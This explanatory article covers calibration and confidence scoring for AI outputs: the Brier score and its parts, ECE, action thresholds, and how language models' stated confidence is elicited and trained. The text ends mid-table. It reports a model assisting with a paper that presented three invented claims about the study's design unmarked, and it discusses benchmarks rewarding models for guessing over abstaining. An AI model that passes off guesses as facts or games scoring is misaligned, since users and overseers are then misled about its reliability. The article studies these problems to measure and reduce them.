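# Acting on an AI system's stated confidence, and distrust of outputs whose guesses are unmarked

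## What a graded confidence estimate says and how it is scored

A confidence estimate is the probability that a person or system assigns to a statement being right. Weather forecasters give one for rain, doctors give one for a diagnosis, and a language model (a program that produces text in reply to a request) can give one for each of its answers. The estimate helps the recipient decide how far to rely on the statement, which matters most when the source is right about some things and guessing at others. Meteorologists developed the usual ways of checking such estimates in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, later adopted these methods and added their own.

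Suppose an AI system answers a request with ten claims. Five are each 75 percent likely to be true, and the other five are each 25 percent likely. The weaker five are unmarked guesses, because the system has poor grounds for them but presents them in the same way as the rest. On average, five of the ten claims are true, 3.75 from the stronger half and 1.25 from the weaker, but the user cannot tell which half a claim belongs to.

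If the system had written "75 percent" or "25 percent" beside each claim in this set, could the user have done anything with those figures? Without them, what should the user do with the list? The answers depend partly on how useful a true claim is and how much harm a false one does. They also depend on what the figures mean and whether anyone can tell good figures from bad ones.

### Calibration, discrimination and overall accuracy

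The figures beside the claims would be the system's stated confidence, which is the probability, given in numbers or words, that it assigns to an answer or claim being right. They would also be a graded estimate because they can take more than one level, unlike a bare answer or a refusal.

Stated confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency, so that of the claims marked 75 percent about 75 percent are true. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give the example of a diagnostic system: among all the patients to whom it assigns a 70 percent probability of a disease, about 70 percent should have the disease. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, write the condition as

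E[y | f(x) = v] = v

where f(x) is the stated probability, y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and v runs over every value that the system ever states.

Overall accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are right. For the ten claims it is 50 percent on average, however they are marked. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A common measure of it is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn true claim has higher confidence than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect separation. Over many sets like the one above, the true grades of 75 and 25 give an AUROC of 0.75.

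If the system marks all ten claims "50 percent", it is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are true. But its AUROC is 0.5, and the user knows no more than before about which claims to use. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, contrasts a similar constant forecast with one that states 80 percent half the time and 20 percent the other half. Both can be calibrated, but only the second separates likelier cases from less likely ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that to judge how useful forecasts are, one must know how often the forecaster uses each level as well as how closely forecast and observed frequencies match. He added that the most useful forecasts generally lie near 0 or 100 percent.

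### The Brier score and its three parts

Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, and his concern was a practical one. Under the scoring systems of the time a forecaster could often do better by "playing the system" than by stating what he thought would happen. Brier wanted a score that gave no such reward. In its present form for true-or-false claims, it is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

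Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence stated for claim i, yᵢ is the outcome (1 or 0) and N is the number of claims. A perfect score is 0, and a system that is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Brier's original version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's. In his worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on today's scale.

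A little algebra shows why the score favours honesty. If a claim is true with probability q and the system states p, the expected score on that claim is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system cannot affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. On a claim that is 75 percent likely, stating 75 percent gives an expected score of 0.1875, while claiming certainty gives 0.25.

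The constant 50 percent scores 0.25 on the ten claims, since every outcome lies 0.5 away from the forecast. The true grades score 0.1875 on average. To see where the difference comes from one needs the partition of the score that Murphy (1973) set out in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the claims by the confidence stated. In group k let nₖ be the number of claims, Pₖ the stated confidence and fₖ the share that is true, and let f be the share that is true in the whole set. Then

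Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far each group's share of true claims is from the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the share of all claims that are true, and is largest when that share is half. For the ten claims it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the true grades, the two groups are true 75 and 25 percent of the time, each 0.25 away from the average, so resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625. Reliability is zero for both the true grades and the constant, so the whole gap between 0.25 and 0.1875 is due to resolution.

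Other ways of marking the same claims bring out what each term registers. The values are averages over many such sets.

| Mark on the stronger five | Mark on the weaker five | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
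| 25% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

A system that calls the stronger claims certain and the weaker ones impossible gets the same score as one that always says "50 percent", but it is more useful to someone who has a record of its past results. Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the improvement available from recalibration, which means replacing each stated value with the frequency observed for it. With the record, a user can read the exaggerating system's "100 percent" as 75 and its "0 percent" as 25, which lowers the score to 0.1875. A record does not help with the constant forecast, because it gives every claim the same value. The swapped grades in the last row can also be repaired this way, because their resolution is intact even though their discrimination runs backwards, with an AUROC of 0.25.

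A single Brier score can mislead when the sample is small. Suppose that three of the stronger claims and two of the weaker ones in a set turn out to be true. The true grades then score 0.2625, worse than the constant. If the claims are independent of one another, the true grades score worse than the constant in about 22 percent of sets of ten, so a short trial can easily rank the better estimate below the useless one.

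The uncertainty term also changes with the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions with four possible answers. Someone who guesses blindly on such questions and states 25 percent confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. This is the same score that the true grades received on the ten claims, even though the blind guesser has no resolution. So Brier scores are comparable only across systems that faced the same claims.

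### Expected calibration error

The figure that machine-learning papers most often report is expected calibration error, or ECE. In its usual form an evaluator sorts claims into bins by stated confidence (for example ten bins, each ten percentage points wide), takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share true in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

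Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration and is easy to read. An ECE of 0.08 means an average gap of eight percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. But ECE doesn't separate useful estimates from useless ones, since the constant 50 percent and the true grades both have an ECE of zero on the ten claims. ECE and the Brier score can also rank systems differently, as they did for several of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested.

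ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For the swapped grades, the worst row of the table, two bins split at 50 percent confidence each show a gap of 50 points, so the ECE is 0.5. With a single bin, the ECE is zero, because average confidence is 50 percent and half the claims are true. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a milder example, in which one bin holds equal numbers of forecasts at 0.35 and 0.65 and the observed frequency is 0.5. The errors cancel, although every forecast in the bin is off by 0.15.

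Using more bins does not always help either. Błasiok and colleagues consider two equally common cases, one false and one true, to which a system assigns probabilities just below and just above one half, respectively. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin, where their errors cancel, and ECE is zero. With an even number, one half is a boundary between bins, so the forecasts fall in separate bins and ECE jumps to almost 0.5. The same paper cites two experimental studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

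Chatterjee and Barber explain why the gap cannot, in general, be estimated reliably at each exact value of confidence. A system may state a slightly different number every time, so no value recurs often enough to yield a frequency, and without assumptions about the data no estimator is dependable at any sample size. Their substitute, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the claims by stated confidence and multiplies each claim's error (outcome minus confidence) by the error of the next claim in the list. Neighbouring errors tend to share a sign where confidence is consistently too high or too low, so their products are positive on average, whereas they average to zero where confidence is right. The constant 50 percent forecast would still pass, because rankECE is zero for any perfectly calibrated forecast.

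### The class behind the number

All of these measures need many claims. A single claim is true or false, and neither outcome shows that "75 percent" was wrong. Lane notes that for a single case only a confidence of 0 or 100 percent can match the outcome exactly, whereas ten cases match 70 percent confidence exactly if seven come out right. So "75 percent" can be checked only as a statement that three in four of the claims given that mark are true. On the same reading, the five stronger claims in the opening set are draws from a large stock in which three quarters are true.

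Any claim belongs to many classes, however, and one must choose which to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) traces it to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Venn's example was the probability that John Smith, a man of fifty, will die at sixty-one. One can look up how many men of fifty do so, but Smith also belongs to narrower groups with different death rates.

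The same problem arises with marked claims. Suppose a system marks 1,000 claims "75 percent" and 750 of them are true. Half of the claims are dates, and 450 of those are right. The other half are job titles, and 300 of those are right. The mark is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 claims, but it is 15 points too low for dates and 15 points too high for job titles. A user who asks mostly about job titles therefore gets an overconfident system, however good its published calibration figure is.

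In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) makes this point against a common defence of risk scores, which courts and other bodies use to predict how individuals will behave. Defenders say that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for members of every group. Hu replies that each person also belongs to countless other groups, and that calibration within one group does not settle what the score shows about that person. Requiring calibration in every group would not solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor could meet that requirement. For any imperfect predictor, one can define a group that contains only the cases it got wrong.

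The constant estimate of 50 percent fits the same pattern. It is right for all ten claims taken together but 25 points off within each half. The resolution term measures what dividing the claims into halves adds.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the reference class problem is real. Users don't need to settle that dispute, which is about what a probability is, because they can check forecasts the same way in either case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure the probability that Alice will die within a year, but anyone with the data can measure the death rate in a large group that includes her. If a model's forecasts for that group imply a different rate, the model is wrong. A calibration figure for stated confidence therefore applies to a new claim only to the extent that the claim resembles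 those the figure was measured on. A system that is right about 75 percent of the time when it says "75 percent" about trivia may be badly calibrated when it says "75 percent" about drug interactions.

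## How a confidence estimate changes what a user should do

Even if the marks of 75 and 25 percent on the ten claims are calibrated, the user has to decide whether 75 percent is good enough. It may be for someone collecting pub quiz questions, since a mistake would do little harm, but it isn't for a nurse looking up a dose.

### The action threshold

Let G be what the user gains by using a claim that is true, and L what the user loses by using one that is false. Leaving the claim unused counts as 0. If the claim is true with probability p, using it is worth on average

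pG − (1 − p)L

and this is positive when

p > L/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50 percent when gain and loss are equal and 90 percent when the loss is nine times the gain.

Doctors call the rule the treatment threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter for clinicians, writes it as C/(C + B), where C is the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease and B is the benefit of treating one who does. Its example is a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung who is allergic to the agent required for the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start treatment at a 5 to 10 percent chance of a clot. The formula implies that they think treating a patient with a clot does 9 to 19 times as much good as treating one without a clot does harm.

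Meteorologists have an older version, the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. A user can pay for protection against bad weather, such as ice on a road, or risk a larger loss. The user should protect when the probability of ice exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. This gives the same answer as the formula with G and L, even though the user pays for protection whatever the weather. Suppose protection costs 2 and prevents a loss of 3. Protecting leaves the user 1 better off if ice forms and 2 worse off if it doesn't, so G is 1, L is 2, and both formulas put the threshold at two thirds.

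The rule rests on several assumptions. Richardson notes that the simple model puts a number on every consequence and that its user cares only about the long-run average. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add that gains and losses must not depend on the probability. They also let patients give harm and benefit different weights. Counting every harm double in effect raises L from 2 to 4 and the threshold from 67 to 80 percent, so a claim with 75 percent confidence no longer meets it.

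### The ten claims with and without marks

Suppose G = 1 and L = 2, so the threshold is two thirds. An unmarked claim from the set has a 50 percent chance of being true, so using it has an expected value of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A user who knows this average should reject all ten claims and get 0, even though five of them are true on average.

With the marks, the user can keep the claims at 75 percent, which are worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 each, and drop the others, which would lose 1.25 each. The claims kept are worth 1.25 in total. The system's overall accuracy is still 50 percent, but the marks make its previously worthless output useful. Someone who knew exactly which claims were true would get 5, so the marks provide a quarter of the value of perfect knowledge.

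### When the user can check

The user can often also check a claim. Suppose each check always reveals whether the claim is true and reduces the user's net gain by c. The user uses the claim if it is true and drops it if it is false, so checking is worth pG − c on average. The table gives the best policy for the whole set, still with G = 1 and L = 2.

| Cost of a check | Best policy, unmarked | Total | Best policy, marked | Total | Gain from marks |
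|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | check all ten | 3.0 | check all ten | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | check all ten | 2.0 | check the stronger five, drop the rest | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | check all ten | 1.0 | check the stronger five, drop the rest | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | drop all ten | 0 | use the stronger five unchecked, drop the rest | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When a check costs 0.2, checking even a claim at 25 percent has a net gain of 0.05, so the marks don't change what the user should do. Once a check costs more than 0.25, checking the weaker claims loses money, and the marks let the user skip them. Above 0.5, it no longer pays to check an unmarked claim or a stronger one. The check costs more than the average loss it prevents, so the user does better to accept the stronger claims as they stand. The marks are therefore most valuable when checks are expensive, and have no value when checks are cheap enough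 that the user would check every claim anyway.

For a single claim, checking is the best choice when

c/G < p < 1 − c/L

The user should drop the claim below that range and use it unchecked above it. The range runs from 30 to 85 percent when c = 0.3, narrows to 60 to 70 percent when c = 0.6, and closes when c reaches two thirds. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical counterpart in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), calling the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. They allowed for tests that are risky or unreliable.

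Real checks make mistakes, and *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the limits of the checking range for a test that sometimes errs. For a check that costs 0.3 and passes 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, the range shrinks to between about 45 and 79 percent confidence. The unmarked set is now worth 0.5 and the marked set 1.625, so the marks add 1.125, compared with 0.25 when the check was perfect. In this example, knowing beforehand which claims are doubtful helps the user more when checks are less reliable.

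### When the marks cannot help

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises doctors to order a test only if the result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. Its example is a patient with typical angina, which is chest pain brought on by exertion. Before an exercise test, the patient's probability of coronary artery disease is 90 percent. An abnormal result would raise it to 98 percent, and a normal one would lower it to 76 percent. Most physicians would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76 percent, so neither result would change what they do.

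The same goes for marks on claims. With G still at 1 and checking again unavailable, a user whose L is above 3 has a threshold above 75 percent and should drop every claim, whether or not the system marks it. A user whose L is below one third has a threshold below 25 percent and should use them all. Marks of 60 and 40 percent, if those were the true frequencies, would help even fewer users, because they would matter only for an L between two thirds and 1.5. The user with L = 2 would get nothing from them. An estimate can serve a wider range of users when its levels are farther apart, which is why the resolution term of the Brier score matters in practice.

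Between those limits, the marks of 75 and 25 percent are worth the most when L = 1, at 2.5 per set. At that value of L, the threshold is 50 percent, the same as the share of claims that are true, so a user without marks has no reason to prefer using the claims to dropping them. Richardson reports the same result for yes-or-no weather forecasts, which help most when the user's cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event.

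Marks that are worthless without checking can become useful when the user has the option to check, as they do for a user with L = 4. If a check subtracts 0.4 from the payoff, this user gets 1.0 by checking the whole unmarked set and 1.75 by checking only the stronger half of the marked set. For the user with L = 2, checking made the marks redundant when it subtracted little from the payoff. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) studies this kind of change in general, including the case where a person gains one extra action. In its theory, information always has value for a rational decision-maker, but more in some decisions than in others.

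### A flag or a number

If the user's only choice is whether to use a claim, the system could compare its confidence with the user's threshold and show a flag, "use" or "do not use", instead of a number. For one user with one threshold, this loses nothing. The ten-claim set has only two confidence levels, so a flag would carry the same information as the numbers. If the user can also check claims, they need two thresholds and three labels: use, check and drop.

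More levels of confidence can help when users differ. Suppose a system produces four claims, with true probabilities of 90, 70, 40 and 10 percent, and flags those above 50 percent. Three users each have G = 1 but different losses. The totals assume that every user knows that 80 percent of flagged claims and 25 percent of unflagged claims are true.

| Loss L | Action threshold | No marks | Flag at 50% | Four numbers |
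|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 1.625 | 1.625 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The flag works perfectly for the user whose threshold it matches but doesn't help the other two. If the system moved the flag's cutoff to 80 percent, the cautious user would get 0.4, but the user with the middle threshold would drop from 1.2 to 0.8.

Stakes vary widely between decisions. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that treatment thresholds vary with the illness, how sick the patient is, and how clinicians and patients weigh the risks, and that they change over time for the same patient. For decisions that depend on the weather, Richardson lists estimated cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft with fuel, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

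Richardson compared forecasts for rain five days ahead. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40 percent of the value of a perfect forecast, but those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Probabilities from an ensemble, a batch of forecasts run from slightly different starting points, did better for all users when each applied their own threshold. ECMWF, the European weather centre where Richardson worked, likewise finds that its ensemble beats its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio. Part of this advantage must come from the additional runs, which contain information that a single run lacks. A fairer test of the value of stating probabilities is to use the same ensemble but have everyone act at one fixed probability. Richardson found that any such fixed threshold also gave limited benefits compared with letting users choose their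 own.

Finer confidence levels are useful near the thresholds that users actually have, especially where a mistake would lose a lot. A wrong decision on a claim lowers the user's expected payoff by (G + L) times the distance between the claim's probability and the threshold, so mistakes about borderline claims do little harm. With G = 1 and L = 2, using a claim at 64 percent loses only 0.08. Rounding confidence to the nearest ten points shifts a claim by at most five points, so this user loses at most 0.15 per claim. But a user with L = 99 needs to tell 98 percent from 99.5, and rounding to tens would put both at 100. Richardson's results on ensemble size fit this pattern. Going from 10 runs to 50 helped all users, while further runs mainly helped those with low cost-loss ratios, who act on small probabilities.

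To rate a system without knowing its users, one can average over possible thresholds. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement over always forecasting the average, equals the overall value for users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The marks on the ten claims have a skill score of 0.25. This average can mislead when real users have similar cost-loss ratios. For heavy rain, which fell on 2 percent of occasions, the ensemble had a skill score of only 0.06, but the users who benefited most got about 60 percent of the value of a perfect forecast.

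*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its score gives 1 point for using a right answer and subtracts t/(1 − t) for using a wrong one, where t is the user's threshold, and averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For stated confidence s, a right answer scores s and a wrong one s + ln(1 − s). The expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. On a claim that is 75 percent likely to be true, stating 75 percent scores 0.40 on average and stating 99 percent scores −0.16, because the exaggeration leads cautious users to rely on the claim when an error would be very harmful to them.

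The score also shows when a group of users would do better to ignore a system, since discarding every answer scores 0. All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested on short factual questions scored below 0, so users who took the stated confidence at face value would have been worse off on average than if they had discarded every answer. Recalibration raised the score of one model, Llama 3.3, from −2.97 to 0.02. A constant forecast of 19 percent, the model's accuracy, would score about the same, so recalibration removed the harm but left users with little help in choosing between answers.

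### Who should apply the threshold

A design between the fixed flag and the number lets users state their threshold and has the system answer only when it is confident enough. Kalai and colleagues propose this for tests of language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Each question would include an instruction to answer only above confidence t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50 percent and 9 at 90 percent. (The paper gives the penalty at 75 percent as 2, but its formula gives 3.) They concede that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. They want the threshold stated openly because one model can then be best at every threshold, which is impossible with an unstated threshold unless the model is always right.

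This only works if the system adjusts its behaviour to the stated threshold, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly did. They told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from almost nothing to 100 times the reward for a right one, and let them decline to answer. The models still answered nearly everything, even when explicitly instructed to base the decision on their confidence. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of at least 10 times the reward, this raised the average score of all ten models in their table. None of those averages reached zero, so a user facing those penalties would still have done better to use none of the answers.

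Training may change this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to adapt to a stated target, and reports that an earlier attempt did not produce different behaviour at different targets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found training on sampled thresholds unstable, so it trains the model to state a probability, and the decision whether to use the answer is made afterwards. The training reward is averaged over a range of thresholds, and if that range covers all of them, the model maximises its expected reward only by stating its honest probability. On present evidence, it seems safer to get a number from the system and apply the threshold outside it. A flag is still reasonable for a product with one kind of user and one kind of decision, provided that its makers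 state the threshold.

### More information and its one condition

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s underlies all these examples. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains it. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by blurring or merging values, without looking at the truth. Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as a second for every user, whatever their stakes and prior beliefs, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. The flag in the four-claim example is a garbling of the numbers because it merges 90 with 70 and 40 with 10, and an unmarked list is a garbling of the flag. So no user of the kind Blackwell considered can do worse with numbers than with a flag, or worse with a flag than with an unmarked list.

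Blackwell's ranking does not order every pair of signals, which is why *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook treatment, calls it a partial order. The flag at 50 percent and the flag at 80 percent are one such unranked pair, because neither can be turned into the other and each suits a different user.

The theorem applies only when the user chooses the best action for each value of the signal. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) stresses that there is no such guarantee for people who follow some other rule, and that better data can make them worse off. Suppose the user with L = 2 accepts any claim marked above 60 percent. Unmarked claims at 50 percent fail that test, so the user rejects them and gets 0. If the claims were correctly marked at 65 and 35 percent, the same user would accept the five marked 65 and lose an average of 0.05 on each.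 Whether real people choose as the theorem requires is a question for experiments.

Exaggerated confidence marks can do more damage. If the system writes "100 percent" on claims that are true 75 percent of the time, a user with L = 5 who believes it will use all five claims and lose 2.5 on average. Recalibration would lower the marks below this user's threshold of 83 percent, so the user would not use the claims.

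## Where a language model's stated confidence comes from and how well it separates right from wrong

The marks of 75 and 25 percent on the ten claims were correct by assumption. With a real language model, the numbers can come from the probabilities it computes as it writes, from its reply when a user asks how sure it is, or from the agreement among several of its answers. Developers can also train a model to state better numbers.

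### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can look up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" where the answer belongs and take the highest as the model's confidence.

This works well for a model that has only gone through pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers adjust the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and score it by the probability it gave to the token that followed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why this favours calibration. If the model gave too much total probability to the responses it rates above some cutoff, scaling those probabilities down by one factor would improve its score, so a model whose training has settled at an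 optimum does not have this error. The argument only rules out an average error above a single cutoff, which is weaker than calibration at every level. Still, OpenAI's published curves for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and poorer calibration after later training.

That later training includes instruction tuning, which turns the predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured its effect on six open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and ran each tuned model with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the assistant's. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised ECE by 13.1 points, and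 the chat template added another 2.7 points of ECE. The smaller of the two Gemma 3 models went from an ECE of 0.06 to 0.42. The tuned model with the chat template, which is the version people normally use, had the worst calibration of the three versions.

Token probabilities are also misleading when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however poor the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but noticed that this problem undermined the comparison. In free text, one fact can be worded in many ways, so the probability of a particular sentence is not the probability that the fact is true. Suppliers of commercial models also often withhold token probabilities,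 as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out.

### Asking the model about its own answer

An evaluator can get around the wording problem by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and reading the probability of the token "true". Researchers call this P(True). It still requires access to token probabilities, whereas asking for a percentage or a phrase such as "very high" requires only text. For each question in ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explain that 25 means a random guess among four options.

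Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True), percentages and phrases as measures of a model's confidence. They had each model rate all four options of a question separately. With the chat template on, P(True) had the lowest ECE for five of the six tuned models. For the larger Qwen3 model, ECE was 0.19 for P(True), 0.68 for percentages and 0.57 for phrases. Three quarters of the options were false, so an ECE of 0.68 means the model gave high confidence to many false answers.

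Part of the excess depended on who appeared to have given the answer. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation than in the user's message, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Only one of a question's four options can be right, so confidence in them should total no more than 100 percent. Depending on the method, it totaled 198 to 315 percent when the options appeared as the assistant's answers and 135 to 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the gaps between assistant and user answers were 8, 11 and 22 points.

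A model tends to write the answer it rates most likely, so having written an answer is some evidence that the answer is right and could justify some extra confidence. The MMLU experiment lacked this evidence because the researchers had put all four options into the assistant's part. But on tests without listed options, including school mathematics problems, answers presented as the assistant's again had higher confidence and worse calibration on average, so the extra confidence was undeserved there too.

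Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest pasting the answer into a user message before asking for a confidence rating. This requires no extra resources and lowered both the expected calibration error and the Brier score. It is less clear that it helps a user choose between answers. When the researchers plotted the ratings of right and wrong answers together, they mostly saw no clear separation. A method that lowers every rating will improve an overconfident model's calibration without improving its discrimination.

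### Asking the same question several times

An evaluator can also estimate confidence by asking a model the same question several times. The model picks tokens partly at random, so its answers can differ, and the confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. This method assumes that the answers will vary when the model lacks the information to answer correctly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains one example where agreement among repeated answers is a useful measure of confidence and one where it is misleading. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for one team member's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Agreement of only one in three would have been a fair warning. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but every reply was 2 or 3, so at least half gave the same wrong number,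 and the method would have assigned that number a confidence of 50 percent or more. One likely cause is that the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. That kind of fault affects every run, so more runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Asking several models removes faults peculiar to one of them, but models also share errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 questions about a folder of financial documents to six models from six companies. Across pairs of models, the average correlation in which questions they got right was 0.43, where 0 would mean no tendency to succeed or fail on the same questions. The correlation fell to 0.21 under a provisional re-scoring that accepted more wordings of a right answer. Its size is therefore uncertain, but on either figure, agreement among several models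 is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

### Why models guess without saying so

Guessing begins in pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model can know them only if the training text contains them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the text, just as a naturalist who keeps finding new species can infer that many remain unseen.

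These errors are avoidable. A program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. Later training could teach a language model to say "I don't know" more often, but the paper argues that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

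If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that knows 60 out of 100 answers and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly will average 70 points if it always guesses, but will get 60 if it admits what it doesn't know. A developer who chooses the version with the higher score will therefore end up with the one that produces unmarked guesses.

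Under the paper's remedy, a stated confidence target t with a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, abstaining still earns 0 but answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t, so the target acts as the action threshold. At a target of 50 percent, each of the 40 guesses in the example loses half a point on average, so the guessing version drops to 40 points while the honest one stays at 60.

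The case for this remedy is theoretical, and the remedy would solve only part of the user's problem because, as with a flag, all answers above the target look alike. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts this limit and prefers thresholds to stated probabilities, partly because thresholds are easy to audit by comparing how often the model answers, and how often it errs, at different targets.

Sánchez reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model assisting with the paper itself, returned correct tables of results along with three invented claims about how the study was built. The claims were in the same tone as the rest and were not marked as guesses. The human author discovered them only by noticing inconsistencies and checking the source files. This single case does not show how often such errors occur.

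### Training on a score for confidence

If right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to report its doubts, a proper score for confidence should. Several groups have built such a score into reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces many answers, a program rates each one, and the developers adjust the model to make the better-rated answers more likely. A method called RLCR uses the reward

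R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence that the model states. The first part rewards being right and the second deducts the Brier score for that answer. If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward is

q² − (c − q)²

so the model does best when it states c = q. Its reward is then q², which also gives it a reason to choose the likeliest answer. Without the first part, a model could collect the best possible reward by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

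*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of this family on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model. One, *Rewarding Doubt* by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, first trains the model on right answers alone and then tunes only its confidence. All training used mathematics problems, while the tests covered eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

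| Training | Maths: right | AUROC | ECE | Other: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
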